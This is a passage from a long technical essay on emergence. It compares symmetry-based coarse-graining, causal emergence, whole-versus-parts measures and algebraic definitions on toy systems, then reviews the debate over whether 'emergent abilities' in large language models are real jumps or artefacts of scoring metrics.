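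Corollary 3 follows directly. Rosas calls the probability of each orbit, given only the orbits of past measurements, an abstract belief. The observer can update it by the usual rule without computing the full belief. Each subgroup of G gives another abstract belief, so the system's hierarchy of levels has a matching hierarchy of beliefs.

An abstract belief need not agree with the full one. By Corollary 3, it equals the average of what the full belief would imply about Zₜ, taken over all the measurement histories that look the same after coarse-graining and weighted by how likely each one is. Corollary 4 gives a condition for exact agreement:

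I(Zₜ; past of Y) − I(Zₜ; past of V) = 0.

If the coarse-grained measurements contain all the information about Zₜ that the full measurements do, then coarse-graining the full belief gives the abstract belief, and the observer gets the same result whether it coarse-grains before or after an update.

### Forty molecules

Rosas illustrates these results with the Ehrenfest gas of n molecules in two chambers. The observer reads each molecule's chamber separately, and each reading is wrong with probability r. Permuting the molecules changes neither the dynamics nor the measurements, and Rosas assumes that it doesn't change the starting probabilities either. The orbit of the microstate is the number of molecules in one chamber, and the orbit of the measurement is the number of molecules read as being in that chamber.

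A full belief has 2ⁿ entries, one for each arrangement of the n molecules, whereas an abstract belief has n + 1. Updating the full belief by multiplying it by the whole table of transition probabilities takes about 2²ⁿ operations. For 40 molecules, that is 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or fourteen days on a supercomputer running at 10¹⁸ operations per second. For 50 molecules, it would take around forty thousand years. Updating the abstract belief for 40 molecules takes about 41² = 1,681 operations, or roughly two femtoseconds on the same machine.

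The fourteen-day figure exaggerates the benefit of symmetry, because almost every entry in that table is zero. At most one molecule moves per tick, so each arrangement has only n + 1 possible successors, counting itself. Skipping the zeros reduces the full update to about 41 × 2⁴⁰ operations, which the same supercomputer could finish in 45 microseconds without symmetry, though the full belief would still need several terabytes of memory. With 100 molecules, the full update would take about four million years even with the zeros skipped, while the abstract belief would have 101 entries. Symmetry does remove the exponential growth, but a fair comparison for 40 molecules is between microseconds for the full update and femtoseconds for the abstract one.

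Hameedi (2026), in *From Exponential to Polynomial*, separates these two reductions in computation in a model of financial volatility. The model has k components that each take one of D values, and volatility depends on their product. An update with the full table takes on the order of D²ᵏ operations. Exploiting the fact that the components switch independently reduces this to kDᵏ⁺¹, and tracking only how many components have each value reduces it to kᴰ. With 20 components of two values each, these formulas give about 10¹², 4 × 10⁷ and 400 operations.

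The last reduction doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2, which requires both the measurements and the dynamics to be symmetric. The measurements are symmetric because exchanging two components doesn't change their product, but the dynamics are not, because each component switches at its own rate. Hameedi presents the reduced method as exact, yet reports significant disagreements between its results and those of the full method. The asymmetry in the dynamics is a likely reason for these disagreements.

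### What the count leaves out

An abstract belief about the Ehrenfest gas does not specify where any particular molecule is. Rosas finds that the gas does not meet the condition in Corollary 4, so the belief also loses some information about the count itself.

A gas of two molecules is small enough to work out. Let there be a 10% chance that one of them moves at each tick and a 10% chance that any one reading is wrong, and let all four arrangements be equally likely at the start. Suppose that the first readings place molecule 1 on the left and molecule 2 on the right. The second readings may either repeat this or reverse it:

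| Second readings | Full belief that exactly one molecule is on the left | Abstract belief |
|---|---|---|
| same as the first | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| reversed | 50% | 93.4% |

Two molecules can't both move in one tick, so if the readings are reversed, at least one reading must be wrong. The full belief accounts for this, but the abstract belief can't, because both readings place one molecule on the left whether or not they are reversed. Its 93.4% is the average of the other two figures, weighted by how often each case occurs. That is the correct probability for an observer who sees only the totals, but it can be a poor guide for one who discarded more detailed readings to save time.

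An observer can also choose a belief of intermediate size. Dividing 40 molecules into two blocks of 20 and tracking the count in each requires 21² = 441 belief entries. Four blocks of 10 require 11⁴ = 14,641. These beliefs retain more of the detail in the readings and are still far smaller than the full belief, which has 10¹² entries.

### Gene regulation

Rosas knew the symmetries of both systems in advance. The Hopfield network has D₄ symmetry because it stores all eight orientations, and the molecules are interchangeable because the model defines them that way. Such cases can show how a known symmetry is useful, but not how many of a system's levels it accounts for or how often symmetry occurs. In the published version, Rosas partly answers this objection by finding the symmetries of Boolean models of gene regulation from their dynamics.

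A Boolean network treats each gene as on or off and gives it a logical rule for its next value. Mo and Bassler (2026), in *State-space symmetry in Boolean network ensembles*, observe that researchers know much less about the symmetries of such a network's overall dynamics than about the symmetries of its wiring. One of their examples has three nodes. A turns on if A is off and B is on, B copies A, and C turns on if exactly one of A and B is on. Writing the values of A, B and C in order, with 1 for on, the network moves between its eight states as follows:

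```
 110 --\
        >--> 010 --> 101 <--> 011 <-- 100
 111 --/

 001 --> 000 (stays at 000)
```

Exchanging 110 and 111 leaves the arrows between states unchanged, since both states lead to 010 and nothing leads to either. No other rearrangement of the states does this, so symmetry gives just one coarser level, with seven states instead of eight. But A and B also form a closed level, with only four states, because nothing in the network responds to C. Symmetry misses this level because the level groups 000 with 001, and no symmetry can exchange those two states when 000 leads to itself and 001 does not. Finding the symmetries from the dynamics therefore can't replace a search for closed levels, even in a network this small.

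Mo and Bassler study a different kind of symmetry. Relabelling the nodes of a network, or exchanging "on" and "off" for some of them, turns it into a network whose states are connected in the same pattern. A three-node network has 48 such transformations, which help explain which logical rules appear together in simulated evolution. But Rosas's levels require a transformation that turns a network into itself, and the only one that does this for the network above is the one that changes nothing.

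Searching over all rearrangements of the states requires the full state diagram, which has 2ᴺ states for N genes. Methods that examine the rules directly can avoid building it. In *Reducing Boolean Networks with Backward Boolean Equivalence*, Argyris, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues (2021) look for genes that stay equal if they start equal, using software that checks whether a logical formula can ever be false. For example, suppose that x₁ will be on at the next step if x₁ is on or x₃ is off, and that x₂ will be on if x₁ is on, x₂ is on or x₃ is off. If x₁ and x₂ are equal now, they will be equal at the next step. The method found genes to merge in 61 of the 85 models in a public repository. For two of those models, the researchers could draw the full state diagram only after the reduction.

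This high success rate suggests that models of gene regulation contain a lot of redundancy, but it isn't evidence for closed levels in Rosas's sense. If x₁ starts off while x₂ and x₃ start on, then x₁ stays off and x₂ stays on for as long as x₃ does, so a model that merges x₁ and x₂ does not apply. The reduction keeps full detail about some states, whereas a coarse-graining keeps less detail about all of them. *Predicting synchronized gene coexpression patterns from fibration symmetries in gene regulatory networks* (2021) uses fibrations, which rest on a similar idea, to group bacterial genes that can become synchronised. Real genes will synchronise only approximately, because biological systems are never exactly symmetrical (*Quasifibrations of Graphs to Find Symmetries in Biological Networks*).

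### Epidemics

The published version gives epidemics as a second example, after the Ehrenfest gas, of abstract beliefs that save computation. According to Rosas, these beliefs make Bayesian inference possible over exponentially large sets of states. For example, if each of 100 people is susceptible, infected or recovered, the population has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible states. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, it is enough to track how many people are in each condition, which leaves only 5,151 possibilities.

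Researchers were using this reduction well before Rosas. *Exact epidemic dynamics for generally clustered, complex networks* (2010) describes how to group the states of an epidemic by the symmetries of its contact network. Rosas adds inference from measurements, which requires the measurements to be symmetric too. If some people get tested more often than others, Theorem 2 does not apply to the totals, even if the disease spreads the same way through everyone.

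Real contact networks are also far from fully connected. *Tensor product approach to modelling epidemics on networks* (2022) states that even minor changes to a uniform pattern of contacts destroy the symmetries that make the reduction effective. *Reducing Spreading Processes on Networks to Markov Population Models* (2019) describes the symmetries of real-world networks as infeasible to find, and the resulting reduction as too small to make realistic models solvable.

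Networks vary greatly in how much symmetry they have. Cardelli, Perez-Verona and colleagues (2021), in *Exact maximal reduction of stochastic reaction networks by species lumping*, studied epidemic models on several real networks. In one, 2,888 nodes fall into 35 orbits, so most nodes have many counterparts. In another, 6,474 nodes fall into 3,690 orbits, so most of the detail remains. Even the first network is hard to treat exactly. If each node is either infected or healthy, there are 2³⁵ states, or about 34 billion, in which all the nodes within each orbit are in the same condition. No symmetry can turn one of these states into another, so the coarse-grained model must keep at least that many states. For the second network, the minimum is 2³⁶⁹⁰, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

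## Do other formal definitions pick out the same levels?

Information closure is only one formal test for an emergent level. Rosas's levels always pass it because they come from symmetries of the dynamics. Other researchers define emergence by how reliably causes produce effects, or by what a whole predicts that its separate parts don't. Some levels that are both closed and symmetric fail these tests.

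Two small systems show most of the disagreements between the definitions. In the four-state chain, states 1, 2 and 3 mix at random and state 4 stays put. The four-position dial moves deterministically from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that a higher level is causally emergent if its causal relationships are stronger than those of the microscopic level. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) explains the idea with a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But while the temperature was necessary for that reading, the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, since countless others would have given the same one.

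The 2013 theory measures causal strength by effective information, which is how much the present state tells us about the next one in the following experiment. An experimenter puts the system into each of its n states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information is the uncertainty about the next state over the whole experiment, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the present state is known.

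In the four-state chain, the four next states come up equally often over the whole experiment, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Starting from state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty, and starting from state 4 leaves none, so the average is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.189 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. If we merge states 1, 2 and 3, the chain has two states that never change, and the effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.189 bits more than in the full description. To apply the theory, we search all the coarse-grainings of a system for the one with the most effective information.

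Merging states can raise effective information in two ways. In the four-state chain it removes noise, because the random choice among 1, 2 and 3 no longer matters. It can also remove convergence, where several causes have the same effect. If states 1, 2 and 3 all moved to state 1 with certainty, the chain would contain no noise, but its effective information would still be 0.811 bits before merging and 1 bit after.

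Researchers have applied the measure well beyond toy chains. McKenzie describes a study in which Klein and colleagues compared effective information at different scales in protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions.

### A closed level with less effective information

On the dial, each position has one certain successor and no two positions share it, so the effective information is the full 2 bits. If we record only whether the position is odd or even, the dial alternates between {1, 3} and {2, 4}, with 1 bit of effective information. This coarser level is also fully deterministic, and it comes from a symmetry, since rotating the dial by half a turn exchanges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. According to the 2013 theory, it is still a worse causal description than the original.

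Adding noise doesn't make effective information favor the odd-even level. If the hand advances with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is, the odd-even level is still exactly closed, because it flips with probability 0.8 whatever the position. But its effective information is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1.28 for the full description, because both descriptions contain the same 0.72 bits of noise and the odd-even one has half as many states.

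Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes when every state leads with certainty to its own unique successor. This makes the gas in a box an awkward case, because in classical mechanics every microstate has exactly one future and one past. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, calls statistical mechanics a typical example of causal emergence because molecular collisions look random while the equations for pressure and temperature are exact. But that randomness comes from an observer's ignorance of the molecules, and the microscopic laws contain none. Hoel replies that models without any uncertainty are unlike most causal models in science, and that only a closed model of the whole universe could exclude it altogether. That is a reasonable defence of the measure's usefulness, but it makes the emergence of pressure depend on which microscopic model one starts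 from.

### Why set every state equally often?

A long-standing objection to effective information is that setting all states equally often is an arbitrary choice. In the four-state chain, an experimenter who sets the microstates equally often puts the system into {1, 2, 3} three quarters of the time. With those frequencies, knowing the current group gives 0.811 bits about the next group, as much as knowing the current microstate gives about the next microstate. The figure rises to 1 bit only because the experimenter at the higher level sets {4} half the time instead of a quarter. If the microscopic experimenter also set state 4 half the time, and each of the others a sixth of the time, knowing the current microstate would give 1 bit too.

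The whole gain therefore comes from changing the frequencies. This is true in general, because coarse-graining cannot increase mutual information when the frequencies are the same at both levels.

The choice also makes the result depend on the sizes of the groups. Hoel considers a chain of eight states in two groups of four, where the system moves at random within its group and never leaves it. Setting all eight states equally often gives 1 bit of effective information, and so does setting the two groups equally often, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory. The four-state chain has the same structure except that its groups have three members and one, and it does show causal emergence under the theory. It is hard to see why unequal group sizes should make a level more real.

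Hoel defends the choice of equal frequencies with the example of a light switch. To find out whether a switch controls a bulb, people compare "up" with "down" and don't weight the two positions by how many atomic arrangements correspond to each. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, compare the procedure to running a separate randomised controlled trial at each scale. This justifies equal frequencies for an experiment at a single level, but it is a weaker justification for subtracting one level's result from another's, because the two results come from different experiments.

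Another reply is that the choice of measure matters little. *Consilience in Causation* tests over a dozen measures of causation from different fields and finds that all of them can increase at a higher level, and that effective information is the most conservative. But Hoel acknowledges in *Now published*, a post in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, that the original theory did not convince everyone, particularly because of effective information.

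### From bits to shares

The revised theory, which Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, first set out as a preprint, starts from two older ideas about causes. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect probable, and necessary to the extent that the effect would be improbable without it. Determinism and specificity are versions of these for a whole system. Determinism is 1 if every state has a certain successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Specificity is 1 if all next states come up equally often over the experiment and 0 if every state leads to the same one. Their sum minus one is equal to

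effectiveness = effective information / log₂ n,

which is the share of the largest possible value that a system with n states achieves. The four-state chain has an effectiveness of 0.811/2 = 0.406, and merging 1, 2 and 3 raises it to 1. In the chain with two groups of four, it rises from 1/3 to 1, so the revised theory no longer overlooks groups of equal size.

The 2013 theory picked a single best level, while the new one divides the credit among several. It follows a path from the full description to a coarser one and gives each level the effectiveness that it adds. On the four-state chain, one path merges two states first and the third afterwards:

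| Level | Effectiveness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| {1} {2} {3} {4} | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| {1, 2} {3} {4} | 0.579 | 0.174 |
| {1, 2, 3} {4} | 1 | 0.421 |

Hoel calls a system more complex if the gains are spread more evenly over the steps. He compared two eight-state chains that both reduce to two groups of four. In one chain, the members of each group were interchangeable, most of the gain came at the last step, and the spread was 1.67 bits. In the other, one member of each group behaved differently from the rest, and the spread was 2.56 bits.

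Hoel also argues that the new theory doesn't depend on setting each state equally often, because effectiveness can rise even when the higher level inherits its frequencies from the lower one. In the four-state chain, effectiveness then rises from 0.406 to 0.811. But the mutual information is 0.811 bits at both levels. The rise depends on the number of states rather than their frequencies, because effectiveness is the mutual information divided by 2 for four states and by 1 for two.

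Each level of the four-state chain that merges two of states 1, 2 and 3 lies on a different path, and Hoel's method can follow only one path. Jansma and Hoel remove this restriction by comparing each level with all the finer levels below it. A level contributes only if its effectiveness is higher than all of theirs. Of the 15 groupings of the four-state chain, five contribute (counting the full description), and they are the same five levels that symmetry gives. Jansma and Hoel's own example is a five-state chain with one source, a two-state cycle and two sinks. Five of its 52 groupings contribute, and the largest contribution comes from the level that separates source, cycle and sinks.

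For the dial, effectiveness no longer picks out the same level as symmetry. It is 1 for both the full description and the odd-even level, so moving to the coarser level gains nothing. In the noisy version, effectiveness falls from 0.639 for the full description to 0.278 for the odd-even level, and no coarser grouping contributes. Jansma and Hoel state that a cycle has no intermediate scale at which its dynamics simplify. That is true if simplifying means becoming more predictable relative to the number of states, but replacing four positions with two and keeping an exact law is a simplification in another ordinary sense.

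Jansma and Hoel used this property of cycles to design systems with a single emergent level. One such system consists of two separate noisy cycles of four states each. The full description has an effectiveness of 0.759, and the level that records only which cycle the system is in has an effectiveness of 1. None of the other groupings contributes, although eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Jansma and Hoel also grew random networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state. As they strengthened the tendency of new nodes to attach to well-connected ones, the contributions moved from finer levels to coarser ones. The contributions were most varied near the strength that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have very many links.

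Hoel objects that closure identifies valid descriptions of a system but does not measure what a level adds. He still checks validity, discarding levels that fail a consistency test closely related to lumpability. Jansma and Hoel report that this test made no significant difference to their results, so they drop it. Without it, "setting" a group of states can be ambiguous, because the outcome may depend on which member of the group the experimenter picks.

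### The gas in two chambers

The number of molecules in one chamber of the Ehrenfest gas is a standard example of a closed level, but neither version of the theory treats it as emergent. Suppose there are 40 molecules, and the one picked at each tick changes chambers with probability ½. Setting all 2⁴⁰ arrangements equally often gives 36.3 bits of effective information, while setting all 41 counts equally often gives 4.0 bits. Effectiveness also falls, from 0.91 to 0.75, because at most one molecule moves per tick, which almost perfectly preserves the full arrangement but is a large disturbance relative to the 41 possible counts.

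The result is different over a longer interval. After 64 ticks, most of the information about individual molecules is gone, and the effectiveness is about 0.03 for the full arrangement and about 0.06 for the count. The level that Hoel's measure picks out therefore depends on the length of a step. For lumpable levels such as the count, closure does not depend on step length, because a level that is lumpable over one tick is lumpable over any number of ticks.

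### Wholes and parts

A different family of measures compares a whole with its parts. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, start from a system that consists of several variables, such as cells, birds or electrodes. A macroscopic variable is emergent on their definition if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives on its own. (A stricter version excludes whatever any pair of parts gives, or any group up to a chosen size.)

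Parity is the clearest case. Suppose a system of n bits keeps its parity with probability 0.9 at each tick, and its next state is otherwise completely random. The present parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, as with the switch that flips with probability 0.1. A single bit gives no information about the next parity, because whatever its value, the other bits are equally likely to make the total odd or even. Nothing about the present state helps predict any single bit of the next one. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling and compare such a variable to a "statistical ghost" that persists without any individual part influencing it.

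In another example, the parity of the present state fixes the first bit of the next state, and the other bits are coin flips. The researchers call this downward causation because a property of the whole determines one of the parts and no single part predicts that bit. All the present bits together do predict it, so the example doesn't contradict Barnett and Seth's result about downward influence, which compares a level with all its parts together instead of one at a time.

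Parity under the first rule is also a closed level that comes from a symmetry, because flipping any two bits at once changes neither the parity nor the transition probabilities. Under the 2013 theory, there is still no causal emergence, because the effective information is 0.53 bits for both the full description and the parity. Effectiveness does rise n-fold, from 0.53/n for the full description to 0.53 for the parity.

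Calculating exactly how much information is unique to the whole is difficult in large systems, and researchers disagree about the right formula. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a simpler quantity. For a macroscopic variable V and parts X¹, X² and so on,

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ I(Xₜʲ; Vₜ₊₁).

Ψ is the information V gives about its own future, minus the sum of what each part separately gives about it. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent. If Ψ is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that carries it. In the magnet with m = ±0.5, for example, three quarters of the spins agree with the sign of m, so each spin alone gives 0.19 bits about the sign at a later time. With N spins, Ψ is about 1 − 0.19N, which is far below zero for any large magnet, so this simple test can't confirm that the textbook example of a macroscopic variable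 is emergent.

Ψ works better when individual parts predict little on their own. Rosas and colleagues simulated pairs of colliding patterns in the Game of Life on a board of 225 cells, and took the types of pattern present as the macroscopic variable. Over 1,000 steps, Ψ was 0.58 bits. In simulated flocks of ten birds, the centre of the flock had a positive Ψ only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was of medium strength. If it was weak, the centre was too easy to predict from individual birds, and if it was strong, the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. This test for emergence in flocks doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the result surprising. The researchers also analysed recordings, taken from an online database, of a macaque's brain activity, measured through 64 electrodes while it reached for objects. The part of the signal that predicted the position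 of the macaque's wrist had a Ψ of 1.275 bits over 8 milliseconds.

The measure applies only to systems with parts, so for both chains let two bits encode the four states, with all four equally likely. In the four-state chain, the level {1, 2, 3} and {4} predicts 0.811 bits of its own future, and each bit alone predicts 0.311 bits of the level's future. Subtracting the two bits' total from the level's gives Ψ = 0.811 − 0.623 = 0.189 bits. The level is emergent however the codes are assigned to the states.

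For the dial, the choice of code decides the answer:

| Code for positions 1, 2, 3, 4 | Odd or even position is the same as | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | the second bit | 0 |
| 00, 01, 11, 10 | the parity of the two bits | 1 bit |

With the first code, one part contains the level, so the level can't be emergent. With the second, neither part alone gives any information about the level, which is as decoupled as the parity of random bits. Rosas and colleagues state that emergence in their theory depends on how the system is divided into parts. This dependence is natural when the parts are physical things, such as neurons. But a Markov chain written as a bare list of states has no parts, and closure and effective information can be defined without them.

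Hoel objects to measures of this kind because mutual information depends on how varied the observed states are. A dial that always started at position 1 would give no information, although each position would still fully determine the next. Rosas and colleagues consider the assumptions behind the 2013 theory too strong for most real data, where nobody can set the system to every possible state. The 2013 theory therefore suits a fully known model, while measures based on mutual information suit recorded data.

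### Dynamics that the original lacks

*Algebraic Emergence* (Egri-Nagy, 2024) starts from Carroll and Parola's requirement that coarse-graining and time evolution give the same result in either order, and adds a novelty condition. A system here is a finite set of states with transformations that an experimenter can apply in any sequence. A coarse-grained version of the system is emergent if no part of the original already behaves the same way.

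The dial fails this test, and Egri-Nagy uses it as an example under its algebraic name, the integers modulo 4. The odd-even level behaves like a switch with two positions. Coarse-graining reveals nothing new here, because the original dial already contains such a switch. Moving two ticks at a time takes the hand from 1 to 3 and back.

The smallest group that passes is the quaternion group, which has eight elements: 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Multiplying i by itself gives −1, so it takes four multiplications by i to get back to the start. The same is true of j and k, and only −1 returns after two steps. Ignoring the signs merges each element with its negative and leaves a coarser system of four pairs. Multiplying twice by i, j or k now leads back to the start. The coarse system therefore has three different moves that undo themselves, whereas the original has only one, so no part of the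 original can match it.

Both coarse-grainings come from symmetries and both are closed. For the quaternions, the symmetry is multiplying every element by −1, which gives the same result whether it is done before or after any other multiplication. So the algebraic definition separates two levels that Rosas's account treats alike. It also makes McKenzie's criterion of novelty precise by comparing the whole's behaviour with everything its parts can do.

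Egri-Nagy surveyed small groups by computer to find out how common this kind of novelty is. One of the five groups with eight elements has an emergent coarse-graining, as do 33 of the 51 groups with 32 elements and 233 of the 267 with 64. But a reversible system that only repeats the same time step never has one, however many states it has, because all its coarse-grainings are cycles that it already contains. No finite, reversible model of an isolated gas can therefore have one. The definition also covers only deterministic transformations, so it can't be applied to the four-state chain.

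### Two attempts at a common frame

In November 2026, two papers tried to find a common framework for accounts of emergence. Liu and Zhang use category theory, the mathematics of objects, the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. They represent each description of a system as a category and a coarse-graining as a functor, a map between categories that preserves how arrows combine. In their framework, a coarse-graining shows emergence only if it improves a chosen attribute, meets the standards of the field that uses it and does more than rename things.

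Liu and Zhang do not count closure as evidence of emergence, though it can be a requirement that a coarse-graining has to meet. This explains much of the disagreement over the dial, where the odd-even level is admissible and the only question is whether the chosen attribute improves. Effective information gets worse. Predictive efficiency, another of their attributes, is the information about the future per bit of memory. It stays at 1 on the dial and rises from 0.406 to 1 in the four-state chain. If the attribute were the memory needed to store the present state, the dial would improve from 2 bits to 1, but any system that lost detail would also improve.

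Symmetry itself can be the attribute. Liu and Zhang reduce polygons with 81 corners to polygons with nine by averaging groups of neighbouring corners. This improves two measures of symmetry for one polygon, but for another it improves one measure and worsens the other. Coarse-graining can therefore increase symmetry here, whereas in Rosas's account the coarse-graining is derived from symmetry.

Separating admissibility from improvement also reveals a weakness in the 2013 theory, which ranks levels by effective information alone, with no penalty for levels that are not closed. In the version of the four-state chain where states 3 and 4 occasionally change places, merging states 1, 2 and 3 raises effective information from 0.73 to 0.86 bits, although the new level is only approximately closed. Liu and Zhang note that later versions of the theory also require the higher level to predict the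 microstates to a set accuracy.

Liu and Zhang let each scientific field choose the attribute, but their framework helps people who disagree find out whether their dispute is about the coarse-graining or about what should improve.

Wolpert and Krakauer start further from coarse-graining, defining emergence as the fact that science seems to need different mathematical languages and theories at different scales. Model theory suits this approach because it focuses on formal languages. Their examples include genetics emerging from chemistry and psychology from neurobiology, where nobody has written down a function from microstates to macroscopic values. Their framework therefore applies more widely than closure or effective information, but it compares whole theories and does not assign a number to one grouping of four states.

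### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether each definition picks out the grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4} in the four-state chain, and the grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} in the deterministic four-cycle.

| Definition | What it compares | Needs symmetry? | Four-state chain | Four-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information closure | forecasts from the level's past and from the full past | no | closed | closed |
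| Symmetry (Rosas) | states that a symmetry of the dynamics exchanges | yes | a level | a level |
| Causal emergence, 2013 | effective information in bits | no | emergent (0.811 → 1) | not emergent (2 → 1) |
| Causal emergence, revised (Hoel) | effectiveness along a path of levels | no | emergent (0.406 → 1) | not emergent (1 → 1) |
| Causal emergence, all levels (Jansma and Hoel) | effectiveness and that of every finer level | no | emergent (adds 0.421) | not emergent (adds 0) |
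| Whole and parts (Rosas and colleagues) | predictions from the whole and from single parts | no | emergent (Ψ = 0.189, two-bit code) | depends on the code (Ψ = 0 or 1) |
| Algebraic (Egri-Nagy) | the coarse dynamics and the dynamics inside the original | no | does not apply | not emergent |
| Category theory (Liu and Zhang) | a chosen attribute before and after | no | emergent for effective information | not emergent for effective information |
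| Model theory (Wolpert and Krakauer) | scientific theories and their languages | no | not computed | not computed |

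## What is called emergence in large language models, and how sudden is it?

The formal definitions of emergence compare two descriptions of the same system, but in research on language models the word usually refers to a comparison between a small model and a larger one.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that come next. They track its progress by the loss, the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. As models grow and train on more data, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, which developers can extrapolate.

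Scores on particular tasks can be much less regular. When OpenAI tested its GPT-3 models on adding three-digit numbers in 2020, a model with about 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got about 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got about 80%.

### An ability that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They began with a general idea of emergence that they traced to Anderson's *More Is Different*: "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They then adopted a narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition keeps Anderson's link between size and novelty but has no counterpart to broken symmetry, which was his explanation for the link.

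The size at which an ability appears can differ from one model to another. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

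Someone who calls an ability emergent may mean that it appears abruptly as models grow, that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models, or that the larger model works in a new way internally. The definition from Wei and colleagues doesn't require any of these. A score that rises gradually will still cross whatever threshold one chooses for having the ability, so smaller models will fall below it and larger ones above it. Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that extrapolation from smaller models would fail, but this follows only if the smaller models show no measurable progress. The definition is still in use, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the suddenness.

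### Four digits at once

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the abruptness usually comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose the correct answer to a sum has four digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, which gives no credit unless every digit is right, the expected score is p⁴. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 6% to 66%.

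A scaling law can produce this pattern without any sudden change in the model. Suppose the loss on each digit is

ℓ = (N/c)^α,

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants, with α negative. Then p = e^(−ℓ), and the exact-match score is e^(−4ℓ). In the table, α is about −0.3, so that each tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | All four right | Average number of wrong digits |
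|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 4% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 0.4 |

Even the exact-match column rises smoothly, but a researcher with limited data could easily see a jump in it. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would most likely score zero. If the researcher tested only the first, second and last models, the score would seem to jump from 4% to 67%.

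The GPT-3 models were spaced in much this way. If every answer had four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to values of p of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. Model size roughly doubled from 6 to 13 billion parameters, then doubled nearly four more times to reach 175 billion, so p rose by about 0.2 per doubling at first and about 0.1 per doubling afterwards. The largest jump in the score therefore came while the improvement per digit was slowing down. This calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues are right, so it isn't evidence for their view, but it shows that the scores are compatible with it.

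To test this, they asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores rose sharply with model size. Performance improved smoothly when measured by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

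They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Its score for abruptness divides the total rise in performance by the typical (root median square) step between one model and the next. A rise of 80 points in four equal steps scores 4, while the same rise in three steps of one point and one of 77 scores 80. By this measure, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those two metrics. The re-scored arithmetic is better evidence because only the metric changed.

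Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. This is exactly right in the four-digit model, where the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each digit right. But the digits in a real model's answer are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, and many tasks can't be divided so easily into separate parts.

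### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought that this work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had considered part of the argument a year earlier. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because abilities also appeared suddenly on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

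Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. If a question has two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the grade from zero to full credit. But a test's average score will jump only if many questions cross this threshold at about the same model size, and the metric doesn't explain why they would.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in the test scores of more than 30 models they had trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; and the GSM8K math word problems in English and in Chinese. On these four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Models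 of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores, so size affected scores only through its effect on the loss.

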